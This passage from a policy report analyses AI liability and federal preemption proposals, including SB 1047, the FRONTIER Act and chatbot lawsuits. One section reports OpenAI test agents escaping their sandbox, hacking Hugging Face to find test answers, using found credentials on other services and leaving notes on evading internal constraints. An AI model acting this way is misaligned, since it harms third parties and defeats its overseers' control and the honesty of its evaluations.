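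Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get the language into the annual defence bill. Trump declared the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and issued his executive order in December. The order's task force can challenge state laws in court, but the order cannot cancel them. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

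The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. It recommended that Congress preempt unduly burdensome state AI laws, leave generally applicable ones in place, and bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. If "penalise" means only fines and prosecutions, the family of the patient who died after a gang used a model to attack a hospital could still sue the developer for negligence. They might lose that claim if Congress wrote the provision to include damages. Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, from the same month, would preempt state rules on catastrophic risk and create new federal liability for developers.

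Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years (quoted in Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

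A negligence suit against a frontier developer would examine those decisions. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the draft expressly spares "common law remedies". The Future of Privacy Forum and Bullock mention exceptions for generally applicable laws and for activities after deployment, but neither lists a separate one for common law. Negligence claims would probably survive even without an express exception, both because negligence is generally applicable law and because the draft's reference to a "law or regulation" resembles the wording in Sprietsma. The draft would probably preempt a state statute that created a new right to sue over careless training.

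State AI statutes were at greater risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies three frontier-developer laws that the draft could preempt: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Bullock expects a wider effect, because courts often consider what a law does in practice as well as what it regulates on its face. In National Meat Association v. Harris (2012), the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling meat from certain mistreated pigs as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state regulate. By the same reasoning, a child-safety law for chatbots might count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining its model.

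The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced on 23 July, is much narrower. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and state rules on how people and businesses use AI. The word "new" fits poorly with the summary's statement that the clause is aimed at existing California, New York and Illinois statutes.

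The two texts would treat a revived SB 1047 very differently. The June draft would probably have displaced nearly all of it, because the bill's duties concerned training and the decision to release a model. The FRONTIER Act would displace the audit and reporting duties, but the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, and the attorney general's power to sue over it, might well survive. An injured person's negligence suit seems even more likely to survive. A developer could argue that a jury may not fault it for failing to report an incident, since "obligations" resembles the "requirement" in Cipollone, but the clause preserving generally applicable law is a good answer.

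In return, state attorneys general who opted in would also gain the power to enforce the federal transparency and auditing duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the auditing provisions of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a state's case would have to wait if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration friendly to the company could therefore sue first and settle for little.

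*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. If officials had to approve a model before release, and the statute also barred additional state "requirements", the developer could rely on Riegel to argue that a jury may not second-guess the approval. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk but creates no general approval process. A decision not to suspend a model would look more like the Coast Guard's decision not to regulate in Sprietsma, which did not preempt state tort claims.

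The Senate talks stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. In the House, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two committees the day it was introduced. The sponsors were still revising the bill in late November, and Congress had enacted no preemption statute by early December.

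### The dispute over preemption

Preemption has support from Trump, many congressional Republicans and companies including OpenAI. But state laws differ less than Houchin suggests, at least for frontier developers. Bullock describes the transparency rules of the three state laws as substantially identical, and the June draft copied some of them almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum does note some differences. California allows 15 days to report most safety incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and set a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. A company that can train a frontier model can manage two reporting deadlines. Houchin's complaint about a patchwork is stronger for smaller businesses that face many state laws on chatbots, hiring software and privacy, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place.

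A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government has more expertise and legal authority than the states. Bullock accepts this and calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far. He still considers it harmful overall as written, because states pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does. Its preemption clause would have blocked laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the models will be more capable. Supporters could reply that the clause would have expired after three years. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of his objection by preempting state law only on subjects where it creates federal duties.

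Other opponents doubted that the federal rules offered in exchange for preemption were strong enough. A House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Thirty-six state attorneys general had urged Congress in November 2025 not to block state AI laws, which attorneys general are often responsible for enforcing.

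The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but agency regulations can displace state law when Congress has given the agency the power to make binding rules on the subject.

### Immunity for auditors

The direct shield against lawsuits in the Obernolte–Trahan texts protects auditors. Both texts would require the largest frontier developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures. If a model the auditor had assessed then caused a catastrophe, victims could not sue the auditor for negligence under state or federal law. The sole exception is for death or serious physical injury resulting from "willful misconduct", so a hospital that lost only money and equipment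 could recover nothing from the auditor. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases.

The definition of willful misconduct comes from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, knowledge that the act had no legal or factual justification, and disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Few auditors who were merely careless would meet that definition. The June text, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), borrowed so heavily from the medical law that one clause still required plaintiffs to describe misconduct involving a "covered countermeasure". The July bill dropped that clause but kept the immunity.

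Without some protection from liability, few firms might agree to audit a model whose failure could cost billions. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois law has the same weakness, and Bullock suggests that under it, the uncertain threat of a lawsuit may eventually be the only thing discouraging companies from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. The federal bills would remove most of that threat and rely on licensing and conflict-of-interest rules instead.

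Developers get no such immunity, and the audits could make them easier to sue. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to publish a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days of receiving it. If the assessment identified a weakness that the developer did not fix, and someone later exploited it, the victim would have good evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

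## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

Suppose a criminal subscribes to a frontier model and uses it to write code that shuts down a hospital network for a week. The company that owns the hospitals loses $50 million to repairs and cancelled treatment. One patient suffers a lasting injury because her ambulance has to drive to a more distant hospital. Nobody finds the attacker. The table treats each proposal as if it were in force, and places the attack in an EU country for the AI Liability Directive and in California for all the other proposals.

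| Law | Who could sue the developer | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US law | The patient; the hospital company, if the court accepts a claim for financial loss; the state attorney general | Negligence: a careless lapse that let a foreseeable attack succeed. Deception: a misleading safety claim |
| SB 1047 | The state attorney general | Breach of a duty aimed at critical harm, which caused the injury or property damage. The attack itself is too small to count as critical harm |
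| AI LEAD Act | The patient; state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General; probably not the hospital company | A careless design, inadequate warning, broken promise or dangerous defect that caused harm |
| AI Liability Directive | The patient or the hospital company | Fault and loss under national law. The court could presume that the fault led to the model's output if this was excessively difficult to prove |
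| White House preemption framework | Probably the same people as under existing law, but the state might lose the power to seek penalties | The same as under existing law |

The hospital company bears nearly all the loss, but neither of the American bills that would expand liability clearly lets it sue, so it would still have to rely on negligence law. The European proposal would have helped it a little, but not with disclosure, because a general-purpose model does not become a high-risk system just because a criminal misuses it.

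### Is existing law enough?

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, told TechCrunch in November 2025 that companies should move fast and leave courts to address problems later under existing law. Courts have started to address such problems, mostly in cases about chatbots and vulnerable users.

The most informative ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with the company's chatbot characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Bloomberg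 Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* overstates the ruling when it describes the court as treating the language model itself as a product.

The judge also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which was enough for a duty of care. She was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The claims against Google may matter more to frontier developers. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate it, and the judge let her sue Google as the maker of a defective component. A developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot could face the same claim.

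The parties settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq notes, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

OpenAI faces many more suits, but the 2026 rulings against it have been largely procedural. In February a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order's title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (California Superior Court, 2026), only describes what the plaintiffs plead. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a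 man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling depended on whether parallel state cases would resolve every claim.

A plaintiff who said her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her got practical help within days. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required less of the company than it might seem.

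The cases against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have also involved disputes over which court should hear them. xAI sued Ashley St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports. In a separate class action over sexual deepfakes, a California judge declined in September to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither dispute settles whether Grok is a product.

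The closest parallel to the hospital attack is a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow disputed in October (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court accepts OpenAI's first argument, supporters of new legislation will have a concrete example of a gap in existing law, but Leamer's position will look stronger if the case reaches a jury.

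Even a win for the widow would not help a business with purely financial losses. The insurer Nippon Life is testing a claim for such losses. It sued OpenAI in March over a person's use of ChatGPT to litigate without a lawyer, alleging interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed legal practice, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Those claims don't depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a product, but they would be of little use to a hospital.

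The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. This overstates the difficulty in American courts, which can order developers to hand over evidence. Chat logs are easy to request and read, but working out from training records why a safeguard failed would take experts and a lot of money, and no AI injury case has yet shown how well a plaintiff can do it.

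### Does liability make developers safer, or only slow them down?

Both sides in Europe could cite a survey that the polling firm Ipsos conducted for the European Commission. In early 2020, Ipsos telephoned about 9,600 European companies and asked what hindered them from using AI. A third named liability for possible damage as a major obstacle, while 57% named the difficulty of hiring skilled staff. Among companies that planned to use AI but had not started, liability was the most cited external obstacle, at 43%.

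The Commission took this as evidence that companies wanted clearer rules, but it is just as consistent with companies wanting less liability, since the survey did not separate the two. The survey also concerned businesses that use AI, like the hospital company, rather than those that train frontier models.

The Commission's 2022 impact assessment compared three options. One would ease the burden of proof, and another would add strict liability for certain high-risk systems, together with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose the third, which would ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability later. The assessment projected that easing the burden of proof would raise the production value of relevant cross-border trade by 5% to 7% and add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. These forecasts covered the effect of legal certainty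 on trade and did not measure whether AI would become safer. Nobody can check them against results because the directive never took effect.

Research on other industries offers better evidence, but the findings are mixed. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Spending on product research rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but fell when they were very high. A company can respond to lawsuits by designing safer products, but if liability costs are high enough, it does better to leave the market.

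Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied suppliers' withdrawal from the medical implant market in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices.

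This is good evidence for Fei-Fei Li's worry about holding the original developer responsible for what others do with its model. Like DuPont, an open-weight developer, which publishes its model for anyone to run, earns little from each user and has little control over them. The comparison is weaker for a company that sells access through its own servers. Such a company can watch for hacking and cut off customers, and it could hardly abandon the product that brings in most of its revenue.

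Evidence from medicine gives some support to the claim that liability improves safety. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) found that preventable hospital injuries rose in five American states after they capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Evidence from small aircraft points the other way. In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that the probability of an accident then fell by about 14%, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect to sue the manufacturer. But the manufacturers had designed those planes long before, so the study provides little evidence about whether liability improves new designs.

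Moderate liability, then, would probably encourage some extra care to prevent a $50 million hospital attack. The research supports less confidence about catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this limit. If a developer with $100 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million because bankruptcy caps its loss at $100 billion. The public would want the developer to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, but its shareholders would object because the safeguard costs more than the expected payment.

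The Future of Life Institute's proposal has this problem. It calls for strict liability because a frontier model could do harm that no victim, deployer or insurer can absorb, but a developer probably couldn't absorb it either. Strict liability would still help victims prove their case, but it would not give the developer the money to pay them. The institute's list of key provisions does not include a duty to insure.

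In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still can. He would combine this with compulsory insurance. The hospital attack might qualify if the same model could have shut down hospitals across the country. A jury would then have to set damages for a disaster that did not happen, which would be difficult because expert witnesses disagree about the probability by orders of magnitude.

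SB 1047's penalties were a modest deterrent by the standards of 2026. Anthropic disclosed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, in a securities filing that November. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalty would have equaled about 13 hours of that revenue for a first violation and a little over a day and a half for a later one. This comparison understates the burden of the penalties because Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

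Insurance prices would be useful evidence here. If insurers start charging less to developers that use particular safeguards, and developers adopt those safeguards in response, outsiders will be able to observe liability changing behaviour. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may also produce some evidence, though researchers will have no obvious comparison group if a developer sells the same model across the whole EU.

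### Should the law act before harm or after it?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of an agent that ran on two of its most advanced models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to a letter from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), the agent escaped its test environment through a software vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to its test.

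The letter describes one agent, but the evaluation group METR later found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI.

The known damage was limited. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company saw no tampering with its public models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also used logins they had found online to enter four other services, and that another company, Modal Labs, described a similar intrusion.

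Hugging Face could have sued for negligence, although a court might have treated its costs as purely financial loss. The federal hacking statute lets victims sue over the cost of responding to an intrusion, but Hugging Face would have had to prove intent. Fortune reported in August that the law was unclear on whether agents are separate entities or extensions of the company. American law does not treat software as a legal person, so the harder question is whether a court would attribute an intention to OpenAI that none of its employees had.

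The AI LEAD Act would not have helped Hugging Face much, since it is a company. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked for an injunction if OpenAI had broken its own safety protocol, and might have sought a penalty by arguing that copying credentials was theft.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, negotiated in public, asking OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In August, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report that included steps to prevent a repeat of the hack, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

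State officials moved faster than any private plaintiff. The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve its records and stop such tests until it could run them safely. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, with an emphasis on children (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). The complaints also cite rogue agents, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of them.

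Supporters of rules that apply before harm can fairly argue that damages would have been a poor response to this incident. Hugging Face's provable losses were probably small compared with what 700 agents could have done to a hospital or a power company. A negligence award covers the harm that happened, so a developer that takes a large risk but causes little harm pays little. Existing state reporting rules may also have missed the incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, unlike the June federal draft, the state frontier laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as injury or property loss. They also cover models that deceive their developers to escape control, which may or may not describe these agents.

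Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A kill switch would not by itself have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to shut down. Better monitoring and an outside check of the test environment seem closer to what was needed.

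The attorneys general's demand shows a danger of acting early. OpenAI was running the kind of test that SB 1047 would have required before release. Banning such tests would prevent a similar escape, but developers and governments would then know less about what a model can do once customers have it. It would be better to regulate how developers contain the tests.

How much liability could have achieved depends on why the containment failed. The letter cites press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. If managers knew of the weakness and judged it too expensive or slow to fix, the prospect of a large damages award might have persuaded them to fix it. If they believed the environment was sealed, an inspector would have been more useful than a lawsuit. The records Iowa could obtain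 in its case may show which explanation is correct.

### Should states or Congress decide?

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has well-funded supporters. One is the political committee Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. TechCrunch reported that the committee had raised more than $100 million by November 2025 and was spending $10 million on a campaign for a national policy that overrides those laws.

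The burden on developers is smaller than the number of state AI laws suggests. A study cited by TechCrunch found that 69% of state AI laws adopted in 2025 impose no requirements on AI developers. Many concern deepfakes or the government's own use of AI.

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois differ only slightly beyond their reporting deadlines. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois add to California's requirements by requiring current filings on ownership and business information, and that Illinois also requires an independent audit. Only the audit looks expensive, and the FRONTIER Act would require audits too. For a company large enough to be covered, these differences are a poor reason to override the laws.

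Higher estimates of the cost of a patchwork come from other fields. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, calculated in 2022 that 50 state privacy laws could cost the American economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That estimate covers a vast number of businesses that hold personal data and assumes that every state passes its own law, so it can't be scaled down to a few frontier developers and three similar statutes. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders say that AI companies already comply with tougher rules in the EU. They believe the industry's real aim is to avoid accountability, which is plausible for some companies but hard to prove.

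Some state laws do restrict what a developer can build. Since August 2026 Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make sexualised images of people without their consent, with fines of $500,000 per violation, and xAI failed to block the law (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). A developer must either change the product everywhere or find a reliable way to treat users in Minnesota differently. If another state defined the banned images differently, the developer would have trouble complying with both laws. But the Minnesota law covers only one use of AI, and the FRONTIER Act appears to leave such laws in place.

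The lawsuits against OpenAI are a more expensive patchwork. Florida sued in June, seeking an injunction and an end to what its attorney general calls a public nuisance. Eight other states sued in October, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims, each under its own state's laws. The eight states share lawyers and long passages of their complaints, which should save some work, but OpenAI could still win in Kansas and lose in Iowa on the same facts. The suits rest mostly on generally applicable consumer-protection, privacy and nuisance laws, so passing the FRONTIER Act could leave most of this expense in place.

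Developers could settle much of the argument over cost by publishing what they spend to comply with each state's frontier law and estimating how much of that they would have spent to comply with California's alone. These figures would be more persuasive than a count of bills.

States can act faster than Congress. TechCrunch reported that Lieu, who supports national rules and was drafting a package of more than 200 pages, had introduced 67 bills in the House Science Committee since 2015, one of which had become law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, also wants a national policy but argues that states can respond sooner to new risks. The record on frontier AI supports him, since three states have enacted safety laws and Congress has passed none.
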